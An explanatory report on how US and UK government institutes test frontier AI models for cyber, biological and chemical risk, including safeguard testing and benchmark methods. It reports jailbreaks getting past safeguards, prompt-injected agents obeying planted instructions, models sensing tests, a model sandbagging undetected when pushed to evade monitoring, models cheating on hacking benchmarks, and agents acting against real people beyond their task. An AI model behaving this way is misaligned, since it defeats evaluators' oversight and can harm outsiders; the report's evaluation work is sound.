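The public will get the model with its safeguards on, but the 6% score understates what a persistent attacker could do, because that score allows only one attempt at each task. If each attempt has an independent chance of being refused, ten attempts at each task will get past the refusals at least once on about 65% of tasks. The score then rises to about 39% in the best case for the attacker, where the model solves every task within its ability the first time it doesn't refuse. A skilled attacker would look for a way around the safeguards altogether instead of relying on repeated attempts.

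Developers also change safeguards after release, or sell the same model with different ones. The system card *Claude Fable 5* describes one model that Anthropic released in two forms. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5, which has the relevant safeguards lifted, goes to a small number of trusted partners. A test of Fable 5 alone would have missed much of what the underlying model can do.

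The government also has its own reason for testing this way. The AI Action Plan treats American models as a preview of what foreign rivals will soon have, and those rivals may not add the same safeguards. The objection still has some force, because testing ability alone overstates the danger of a product that is hard to misuse. To judge the product, testers also need to know how well its safeguards work.

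### Testing the safeguards themselves

To test safeguards, testers try to make the normal version of the model give answers it should refuse, using inputs known as jailbreaks.

The American and British institutes both tested the built-in safeguards of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. NIST reported that the American testers got past them in most cases using publicly available jailbreaks. The British testers also used private methods of their own and found that they could routinely get past the safeguards. According to NIST, these results were in line with earlier research on other AI systems, so they did not show that Anthropic was unusually careless. NIST also noted that developers may have other defences against misuse, and that people disagree about which requests are harmful.

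The safeguards of 2026 are stronger, though testers still find flaws in them, including some at OpenAI and Anthropic that CAISI helped uncover. The 2024 result is still a good reason to keep the two kinds of test separate. If testers had seen only that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused harmful requests, they might have concluded that it was safe without learning what it could do or how easily someone could bypass its safeguards.

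A developer that wants both answers therefore has to supply two versions, and the normal one has to be nearly finished, which may be hard to arrange before a launch. The version of o1 that the institutes tested lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned for the public release. It was suitable for testing ability, but trying to break its safeguards would have revealed little about the product people were going to use. This may be why the institutes did not test the safeguards.

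### Models that can tell they are in a test

Refusals are easy to see in a transcript, but it is much harder to notice when a model recognises a test and behaves differently because of it. Removing the safeguards does not help with that. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 can often tell a test from real use, even when it does not mention this in its reasoning. Mowshowitz, who quotes the finding in *Claude Opus 4.6*, expected later models to get better at recognising tests and to mention it less. He also agreed with Anthropic that this ability was not yet distorting the results much.

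Knowing that it is being tested may not change a model's score on a test of ability, because this knowledge doesn't help it answer questions it otherwise couldn't. The score becomes misleading if the model has a reason to do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra* reported that the model could underperform in tests without detection when the company's researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. This finding doesn't show that the model does so in ordinary testing.

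Tests of safeguards are more easily distorted, because a model that suspects it is talking to a tester might refuse more strictly than it would with a customer, making the safeguards look better than they are. Testers can make their tasks more like real use and compare the results with the model's behavior after release. They can also look for suspicious patterns, such as a model failing an easy task after solving harder ones of the same kind, and compare the results with those from a good test of an earlier version.

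### The danger of handing over an unguarded model

A copy of a powerful model with no safeguards would be valuable to a criminal or a foreign intelligence service, and each additional group with access increases the chance of a leak. The risk also depends heavily on the form of access. If testers have the model's weights, a thief could copy them and run the model anywhere. A thief would need a tester's account if testers could only use the model remotely on the developer's computers, and the developer could close that account.

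Remote access is therefore the safer choice for most tests. The developer can limit it to a few named people, log its use and end it after a week, though the testers lose some privacy. The added risk also depends on who already has such a copy. Anthropic had supplied Mythos 5 to trusted partners outside the government, so including government testers only modestly expanded the group that had it.

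Besides theft, there is a risk that a model will act outside the test. In August 2026 UK AISI reported that during one of its hacking tests, AI agents had taken actions against real people that went well beyond their task. The testers had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs the agents used it against real systems. UK AISI paused its most dangerous hacking tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It restricted internet access, began to monitor tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its work.

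Nothing similar has become public about CAISI, and the British institute did not blame missing safeguards. But testers have more reason to be careful with a model that is less likely to refuse requests. An agent in a sealed sandbox cannot harm anyone outside it, but testers also learn less about what it would do on the open internet.

### The TRAINS Taskforce

The TRAINS Taskforce brings in experts from other parts of the government to help CAISI judge all of this. The Commerce Department announced the taskforce on 20 November 2024, under President Biden, one day after publishing the test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The taskforce was about eighteen months old when *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* called it new in May 2026.

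The mistake is understandable, since few people outside the field had heard of the taskforce before the May announcement. NIST had also updated its old web page about it on 4 May 2026, the day before it announced the three agreements. The page, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, still gives the original date, and lists these first members alongside the institute, which chaired the group:

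- from the Department of Defense, its central office for digital technology and AI, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks;
- the Energy Department, with ten national laboratories that belong to it;
- Homeland Security, with its cyber defence agency, CISA;
- the government's medical research agency, the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

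NIST added in the update that the taskforce had grown under CAISI's leadership to include participants from "more than 10 agencies". It did not name the new agencies.

The founding announcement assigned the taskforce nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and "conventional military capabilities". The last item is the closest official basis for the "military misuse" that some reporters mentioned in May 2026, although they did not cite it. The members were to develop test methods together, assess national security risks and carry out red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. In May 2026 NIST described a smaller role, which was to take part in tests and give feedback.

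In the o1 test, a few weeks after the taskforce began, specialists from the NSA and CISA read the records of the model's attempts at the hacking puzzles. They commented on how difficult and realistic the puzzles were, and on what the results might mean for real attacks. NIST wrote that experts from the NIH and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests. It did not say that the taskforce had arranged the experts' help with either set of tests, but all four organisations were among the taskforce's founders.

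This helps because a puzzle score of 45% means little to a minister or a company director, and someone who has investigated real intrusions can say whether the solved puzzles resemble anything an attacker needs to do. The national laboratories contribute a different kind of knowledge. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), one of the ten, announced in December 2024 that it had joined.

### What classified environments allow

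Some of these experts know things that they are not allowed to discuss outside cleared premises. Testers need to know the right answer to grade a model's reply, and in parts of nuclear weapons work that answer is secret. On ordinary computers, they could not write down the question or explain what was wrong with the reply. In a classified environment, they can use secret material in the tasks, compare the answers with it and discuss the results in detail. They could also build a copy of a sensitive government network and test whether the model can break into it. Secret questions are also unlikely to end up in a developer's training data.

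The best documented example is a partnership outside the CAISI agreements, between Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. Since February 2024 they have had an arrangement in which the NNSA tests Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. Anthropic wrote in the Opus 4.6 card that it runs no tests of its own in this area. To protect secret information, the NNSA gives the company only "high-level metrics and guidance", and Anthropic does not publish the results.

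This arrangement gives Anthropic an assessment it could not lawfully or competently make alone, but it also makes the model's flaws harder to fix. Testers can ordinarily show the developer the exact question and answer that revealed a flaw. After a secret test, the company may learn only that its model did too well on some topic, so it has to strengthen the safeguards without seeing what went wrong. Anthropic says the tests have nevertheless helped the two sides develop safety measures together.

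Getting the model into such a place is hard in practice, because secret questions cannot go over the internet to a company's usual servers. The developer would have to install a copy on cleared government computers or on a commercial system with the same clearance. This has an advantage for a reduced-safeguard version, because the people and machines around it are strictly controlled. But the copy, including its weights, may then be outside the company's own buildings. The Pentagon's deals with AI companies in spring 2026 suggest that the industry can manage this if it is willing.

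It is unclear how often CAISI does any of this. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the three companies' models "will be tested in classified environments", but NIST had written only that the agreements support such testing. CAISI would have little reason to use classified environments for many tasks, since ordinary hacking puzzles and published biology questions contain no secrets, and classified work is slow and excludes anyone without a clearance.

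## Testing for cyberattack capability

Cybersecurity is the first risk named in CAISI's mandate, and the centre's testing methods are more public there than in any other area. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* noted in May 2026 that the TRAINS Taskforce had not disclosed which benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing models) it would use. But CAISI has published several evaluations of Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with scores for some American models alongside. These evaluations are not about models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft or xAI, and CAISI may test those companies' models differently.

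### What the testers measure

Breaking into an organisation takes several skills. The attacker has to find a flaw in software the organisation uses, then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to gain some control over the machine. The attacker then carries out the intrusion, moving from one computer to the next until reaching something valuable. A model can be good at one of these skills and poor at another, so evaluators use different tests for each.

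The most common test is the capture-the-flag puzzle, in which a model has to find a secret code hidden in a deliberately vulnerable system. Cybench, a public benchmark, has 40 of them. CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI assembled from an Arizona State University training platform, has 285 difficult ones. UK AISI grades its tasks by how much experience a person would need to complete them. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* described four levels, from tasks suited to technical people who know little about security to tasks that call for experts with more than ten years in the field.

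Other benchmarks use real flaws in real software. In CVE-Bench, the model has to exploit a publicly known vulnerability, and a program watches the target for an agreed effect, such as a server that stops responding. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that the model gets a flawed version of the software along with the fix, so it does not have to find the flaw. The model earns credit for up to 16 results, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code. A score of 40% could therefore mean many partial exploits or a smaller number of complete ones.

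To test a model on a long intrusion, testers build a cyber range, a simulated network with a chain of weaknesses. UK AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The full attack takes 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Testers count the steps a model completes and how often it reaches the end. A model stuck at step 11 gets no credit for later steps it might have completed. UK AISI also notes that a model may stall because it lacks hacking skill or because it is bad at sustaining a long plan.

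These tests are least useful for measuring how well a model can find unknown flaws in real software. ExploitBench and CVE-Bench both start from a flaw that somebody has already found, and a puzzle contains a flaw that its designer meant people to find.

### DeepSeek and Kimi in 2025

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The comparison used 19 benchmarks, some of them private. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks.

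CAISI found that one American model matched DeepSeek's V3.1 across 13 performance benchmarks at 35% lower cost on average, despite DeepSeek's reputation for low prices. DeepSeek's models were also easier to manipulate into acting against their users. Agents built on the most secure of them were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that testers had planted for them to encounter.

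In December CAISI added Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and gave these hacking scores for it and six of the earlier models, as percentages of tasks solved:

| Model | Cybench | CVE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73.5 | 65.6 |
| Opus 4 | 46.9 | 66.7 |
| gpt-oss (open-weight) | 49.5 | 42.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 40.0 | 50.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 40.0 | 36.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 35.5 | 36.0 |
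| DeepSeek R1 | 16.7 | 26.7 |

The order of the models depends on the test. Opus 4 was far behind GPT-5 on Cybench but slightly ahead on CVE-Bench. Kimi tied with DeepSeek V3.1 on Cybench and beat it by 14 points on CVE-Bench. CAISI called Kimi only a modest improvement on V3.1, which seems fair, because CAISI's version of CVE-Bench appears to have about 15 tasks, so 14 points would be about two tasks. CAISI did not estimate Kimi's lag in months, but it ranked Kimi below the older GPT-5 and Opus 4 on hacking and software tasks.

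Models had also earned some points by cheating. In a study of its own test records, CAISI found that GPT-5 and an older OpenAI model, o3, had sometimes solved Cybench puzzles by looking up published solutions online. On CVE-Bench, several models produced the required effect without exploiting the intended vulnerability. GPT-4o, for instance, disabled a server by overwhelming it.

Successful cheating was fairly rare, though, and CAISI found only three cases by GPT-5 on Cybench. Even if all three had counted as full tasks in the published score, they would account for only 7.5 points of GPT-5's lead of more than 33 points over V3.1. CAISI used an AI tool to find the cases in transcripts, and people then checked them, but CAISI warned that the tool could have missed some.

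### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight-month lag

CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026, four days before it announced the new agreements. It ran nine benchmarks in five areas: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Seven were public. The other two were a restricted set of abstract puzzles and PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in a different programming language. (*U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* counted PortBench as a tenth.)

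CTF-Archive-Diamond was the only benchmark that tested hacking. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71% of its puzzles and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 solved 46%. V4 and the small, cheap GPT-5.4 mini each scored 32%, though CAISI ran V4 on only some of the puzzles and estimated its results on the rest. The models ranked similarly on PortBench, where GPT-5.5 scored 78%, Opus 4.6 60%, V4 44% and GPT-5.4 mini 41%. All four scored almost the same in mathematics.

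CAISI concluded from this that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, and that V4 therefore trailed the American frontier by about eight months.

The cost finding was more favorable to DeepSeek than the one in 2025. V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks CAISI compared, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model left after CAISI excluded those that did much worse on public benchmarks or cost much more per token.

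UK AISI reported a far bigger saving because it compared V4 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which had similar hacking ability. On tasks that both models always solved, V4 cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. An attacker who could use GPT-5.4 mini instead of Opus 4.5 would save much less by switching to V4. But OpenAI can watch for misuse of its own model and ban the attacker, whereas nobody can monitor or ban someone running V4 on private machines.

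### How many scores become one

To compare models across all its benchmarks, CAISI borrows from item response theory, a method for marking school and psychological tests. The method treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Every model gets one number for ability and every task gets one for difficulty, and the gap between the two gives the chance of success. On the scale CAISI uses in its charts, the formula is:

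chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) / 400))

A model facing a task equal to its own ability succeeds half the time. Every extra 400 points of ability multiplies its odds of success by ten. Take one model with an ability of 1000 and another with 1400, and give them three tasks:

| Difficulty of the task | Model at 1000 | Model at 1400 |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 91% | 99% |
| 1000 | 50% | 91% |
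| 1400 | 9% | 50% |

CAISI has to work backwards from the tasks each model solved, using a computer to search for the abilities and difficulties that best fit those results. It can therefore compare models that were given different tests. Suppose testers give the weaker model only the easy tasks and the stronger one only the hard tasks. The raw scores would be 91% and 50%, which would put the weaker model ahead. If other models have been tested on both sets, their results show that one set is much harder, and the method ranks the two models correctly.

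CAISI scored GPT-5.5 at 1260 points, Opus 4.6 at 999, V4 Pro at 800 and GPT-5.4 mini at 749. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro means its odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. If V4 Pro solves a task one time in ten, GPT-5.5 should solve it about six times in ten.

CAISI converts the gap in points into months by plotting the best American and Chinese models by release date and measuring how much earlier the American models reached the same score. For V4 it used results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, including older ones. It gave each of the five areas equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its area.

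### Disputes about the score

By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old, not eight. CAISI replied that DeepSeek had selected the benchmarks in its report, whereas CAISI had committed to its own set before seeing any results. CAISI also used non-public tests, whose questions were unlikely to be in a model's training data. Committing in advance is good evidence against picking benchmarks after the fact, but it doesn't show that CAISI chose the right set. V4 was nearly level in mathematics and far behind in programming, so a different mix of subjects would have produced a different lag.

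The method also assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability, which fits poorly with results like those of GPT-5 and Opus 4 in 2025. CAISI defends this version of the method as simple and good at predicting results, and promised to explain the method more fully "in the near future".

Checking the method also matters because the government has a stake in the results. When CAISI published its 2025 evaluation, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said it was clear "that American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. Outsiders can check a good deal of the evaluation by downloading the Chinese models and running the public benchmarks on them. To test its own set-up, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published result on one science benchmark. But outsiders cannot repeat PortBench, or any test of a model that its developer has not released.

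*U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* raised the broader objection that government tests before release could slow American developers down. It favoured a standard set of tests for the whole industry but wanted the market to produce it. CAISI's practice already falls somewhere between government and market testing, since many of its benchmarks come from universities and companies, including OpenAI.

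The eight-month figure is the wrong one to quote for cyberattacks because hacking made up only a fifth of it. UK AISI looked at hacking alone and found V4 comparable on its puzzle-style tasks to Opus 4.5, which was then five months old. But on The Last Ones, V4 did worse than an American model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking ability. By July, CAISI was calculating a separate cyber score.

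### What Mythos showed

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic publication, calls it the first AI model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that defend important software, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. That number is impressive but hard to interpret as a measure of the model's capability, since it also depends on how many people were looking, where they looked and how much computing power they used.

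UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that, under controlled conditions, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish a 32-step test called The Last Ones, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Opus 4.6, completed 16.

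Mythos succeeded in three of ten attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The testers also capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos was still improving as it approached the cap, and the testers expected it to do better with more tokens.

The range was easier than most real targets in other ways. It had no defenders, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and the model began with access to the network. UK AISI therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company systems once inside, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack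 machinery.

Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos in May, and it finished The Last Ones in six out of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck. Finishing Cooling Tower is stronger evidence of progress, since no model had done it before.

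OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model, after Mythos, to complete one of UK AISI's full attack simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The institute had estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that both models had since gone well beyond the faster trend, though it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

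CAISI's own scores for Mythos appeared in July, in its assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. ExploitBench scores are percentages of the available credit, and the others are percentages of puzzles solved:

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57.2 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 | 39.3 |

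Mythos had a clear lead at building exploits. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher on the puzzles, but the difference was smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. A government that tested only with puzzles would have had no reason to single out Mythos.

The assessment also gives rare detail about CAISI's access to models. CAISI reached the American models through cloud services and apparently did not hold the weights. For these scores, it used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the outer layer of safeguards turned off, but the refusals that developers train into the model were still active. CAISI wrote that it had tested no version without those refusals, so the scores may slightly understate what the models can do.

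### The open-weight models of summer 2026

CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. UK AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was four months behind the best closed models on short tasks and nearly seven months behind on cyber ranges. Through most of 2025, it had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models. UK AISI regards the lag as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards.

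Those safeguards do little on an open-weight model even before anyone removes them. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests, but it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which involve the same kind of work without a stated criminal purpose.

Later in July the British and American centres jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, before the company had released the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that the model scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It never managed to run arbitrary code, the most serious result, while the best models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws. On The Last Ones it reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. The testers based Kimi's combined cyber score on ExploitBench alone, so it is less certain than the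 scores of other models.

GLM-5.2's 24% is also slightly higher than the 21.4% CAISI reported for it on the same benchmark two weeks earlier. A difference of a few points between separate reports should carry little weight.

Z.ai followed with GLM-5.3 in August. It held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards because it considered the model so capable at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques still got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but others also found the model unusually capable. In an assessment of 17 September, CAISI rated it the most capable open-weight model at hacking. The security research firm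 Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and it completed three at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

### The three signatories and the problem of easy tests

In its comparisons with DeepSeek, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5.2, CAISI named American models only from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that had signed memoranda in 2024. Its published score tables include no hacking results for Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok or any Microsoft model, so the public cannot use them to rank the three companies' models against Mythos, GPT-5.5 or even the Chinese models. CAISI may have such scores from its work under the May agreements.

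If CAISI does test the signatories' next models, it will need harder tasks than some of those it has used. A benchmark is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, all five models scored between 95% and 100% on each mathematics test, so those tests were saturated and could no longer show which model was best.

Under CAISI's formula, a test that is too easy can hide a large difference between two models. On a test of 40 tasks, each with a difficulty of 1000, a model with an ability of 1800 would solve each task with a probability of 99% and get a perfect score about two times in three. A model with an ability of 2200 would have ten times the odds of solving each task and get a perfect score 96% of the time. After running each model once, testers would probably see two perfect scores. They could tell that both models were above a certain level, but not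 that one was far stronger.

CAISI's hacking benchmarks had not reached that point in July, when even Mythos got little more than half the available credit on ExploitBench. Ranges are becoming outdated faster. No model had finished The Last Ones before April 2026. By late July, four publicly available closed models had finished it, the best in seven of ten attempts, and Kimi K3 had done so once in ten. UK AISI had already warned in April that ranges without defences would soon fail to distinguish between the strongest models. It planned new ranges with active monitoring and staff who respond during an attack.

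Experts need a long time to build such ranges, and a developer with a model to launch will not want to wait for them. The classified cyber benchmarking that the White House ordered in June 2026 may give the government harder tests, but the public is unlikely to see the scores. The old ranges will still be useful for testing open-weight models, which are further from completing them reliably.

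## Testing for help with biological and chemical weapons

Testers cannot let anyone build a biological or chemical weapon to see whether a model helps, so they test something safer and then judge what the result means for the real danger. Tests of hacking can be more direct, because testers can let a model attack a practice network and see whether it gets in.

Testers are trying to measure uplift, the advantage a model gives people over working without it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that testers specify who the attacker is, what tools that person already has and which obstacle the model might remove. Uplift can vary greatly with the attacker, since explanations of basic laboratory technique could help a beginner a great deal but be no help to a trained virologist.

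Measured uplift also depends on what the people without the model can use. Many studies compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) instead compares Beam with models that anyone can already download, and concludes that Beam's contribution to biological weapons is "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline". This is a fair way to judge one release, but if every developer measures its model against those already available, each release can look harmless while the help an attacker can get keeps growing.

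CAISI's mandate lists biosecurity and chemical weapons as separate risks. *It's time we took chem out of chem bio*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that a disease can spread from person to person, whereas the amount produced and released limits the harm from most chemicals. The same amount of help from an AI model could therefore be much more dangerous in biology than in chemistry, and a good result in one field doesn't remove the need to test the other.

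### Questions, tasks and expert judgement

Answers to knowledge questions are the easiest evidence to gather. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a public set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that has both peaceful and harmful uses. It includes 1,273 questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), four open-weight models scored 78% to 86% in biology and 65% to 77% in chemistry.

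A low score on such a test would be reassuring, because a model that can't answer basic questions can hardly teach the basics. A high score is much weaker evidence that the model could help someone make a weapon, because picking the right answer from a list is easier than working out a plan, and the training data may have included public questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* warns that higher accuracy on the chemistry questions does not by itself demonstrate "operational chemical-weapons capability".

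Many of these tests are also getting too easy. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, applied item response theory, which CAISI also uses to compare models. It found that many tasks no longer give useful information, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that may bear on real-world risks. The average score over all the questions could therefore barely change while models improve at these difficult tasks.

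Models and people still score very differently on harder questions. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside test of OpenAI's model in the weeks before its November release. The model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks difficult questions drawn from laboratory work, while experts with doctorates scored 21.6%. SecureBio left out the questions the model refused, so the score measures the model's knowledge rather than what an ordinary customer could get from it.

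Protocol and troubleshooting tasks are closer to laboratory practice. Testers ask a model to correct a protocol, which is the written procedure for an experiment, or to explain why an experiment failed. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a model specialised in the life sciences, includes several such tests. Other tests give a model tools and a longer task. SecureBio asked GPT-6.2 Astra to rebuild biological AI tools from the papers describing them, and the model beat the published results in some cases.

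*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and asked the model to estimate how likely each experiment was to support a given hypothesis. Because the results were unpublished, the model was unlikely to have memorised them. In another test, the model planned and ran work in a simulated laboratory, with harmless organisms standing in for dangerous ones. Such tests can show that a model reasons well about experiments, but not that a person would manage to carry out its instructions, because a simulation leaves out handling mistakes and contaminated samples.

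In expert red-teaming, specialists work with the model, and they or a separate panel judge the results. Anthropic had teams do this with Claude Mythos 5.2 on harmless research problems, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the findings. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at searching the literature and at computation, but poor at judging which ideas were new or which technical details mattered.

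An exercise like that can show how a model fails, which a percentage score cannot. Its weakness is that participants guess how they would have done without the model, rather than trying the task without it. In one of the two scenarios, 13 of 16 participants believed they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model, and in the other, 14 of 16 believed the same. The number of experts also tends to be small. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's earlier testing, estimates that fewer than ten experts may have taken part, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons.

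### DualChem

Scale AI published DualChem in October 2026 under its agreement with CAISI. DualChem combines questions for models with a comparison of people working with and without a model. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes 600 questions about laboratory chemistry, from designing molecules to making, purifying and checking them. Chemists wrote the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level expertise checked them. CAISI and other government specialists helped set the scope and categories.

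DualChem's questions are deliberately ambiguous. A question could come from a student with a failed experiment or from someone planning an attack, and the correct answer would be the same for both. Many older safety tests ask for something openly harmful, which a model can learn to recognise from the wording. Sehwag, who led the research, gave FedScoop the example of a question about synthesising a protein, where the same process could produce a good or a bad material.

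Scale ran more than 30 frontier models on the questions. The models averaged about 50%, and the best reached about 67%. Sehwag's post gives only these summary figures, and individual models' scores are in a separate document. Scale also tested people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, who scored about 32% without a model and about 48% with one. This gain of about 16 percentage points was measured in people with some training, and it may be larger or smaller for others.

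The models often recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose and answered it anyway. Sehwag told FedScoop that this surprised her most. She had expected models to refuse when they rated the risk as high and the benefit as low, but found no such pattern. The models' ratings of how serious the danger was also agreed only weakly with those of experts.

Not every answer is a failure, because the questions were designed to have legitimate uses. A model that refused all 600 would look very cautious but be useless to chemists. The finding is more useful as a warning about one kind of safeguard, since developers cannot assume that a model will act on a danger it detects.

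Like other written tests, DualChem measures whether people and models answer chemistry questions correctly, and those who do may still be far from able to make a usable weapon. Scale kept the test data private, which makes the test more useful to the government. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones, meaning that they do better on familiar questions than their general ability would suggest.

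Neither Scale nor FedScoop reported that CAISI has used DualChem on an unreleased model. The work took 20 months from the signing of the agreement to publication, and developers released several generations of models in that time. The process would need to be much faster to keep up with them. Fenkell said Scale could "easily" repeat it in other fields.

### Trials with people

A controlled trial is the most direct way to measure uplift. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a model, give both groups the same tasks and compare the results. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group does better because it started with more skilled people.

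Some trials take place entirely on computers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners worked on biology problems, some of which took them up to 13 hours. Access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Four benchmarks also had scores from experts using only the internet, and beginners with models did better than the experts on three of them. Models working alone often did even better, so the beginners were not getting the most out of them. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting potentially dangerous information despite the safeguards.

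The result looks alarming, but the participants did no physical laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such help carries over to physical work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts laboratory. The researchers assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous exchanges, were off.

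All participants had the same five tasks, which together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. They got safety training and a short course on using language models, but no written procedures or coaching. They had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

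The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a ratio of 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The data are therefore consistent with models greatly reducing the success rate, having no effect, or raising it to more than two and a half times the rate without them.

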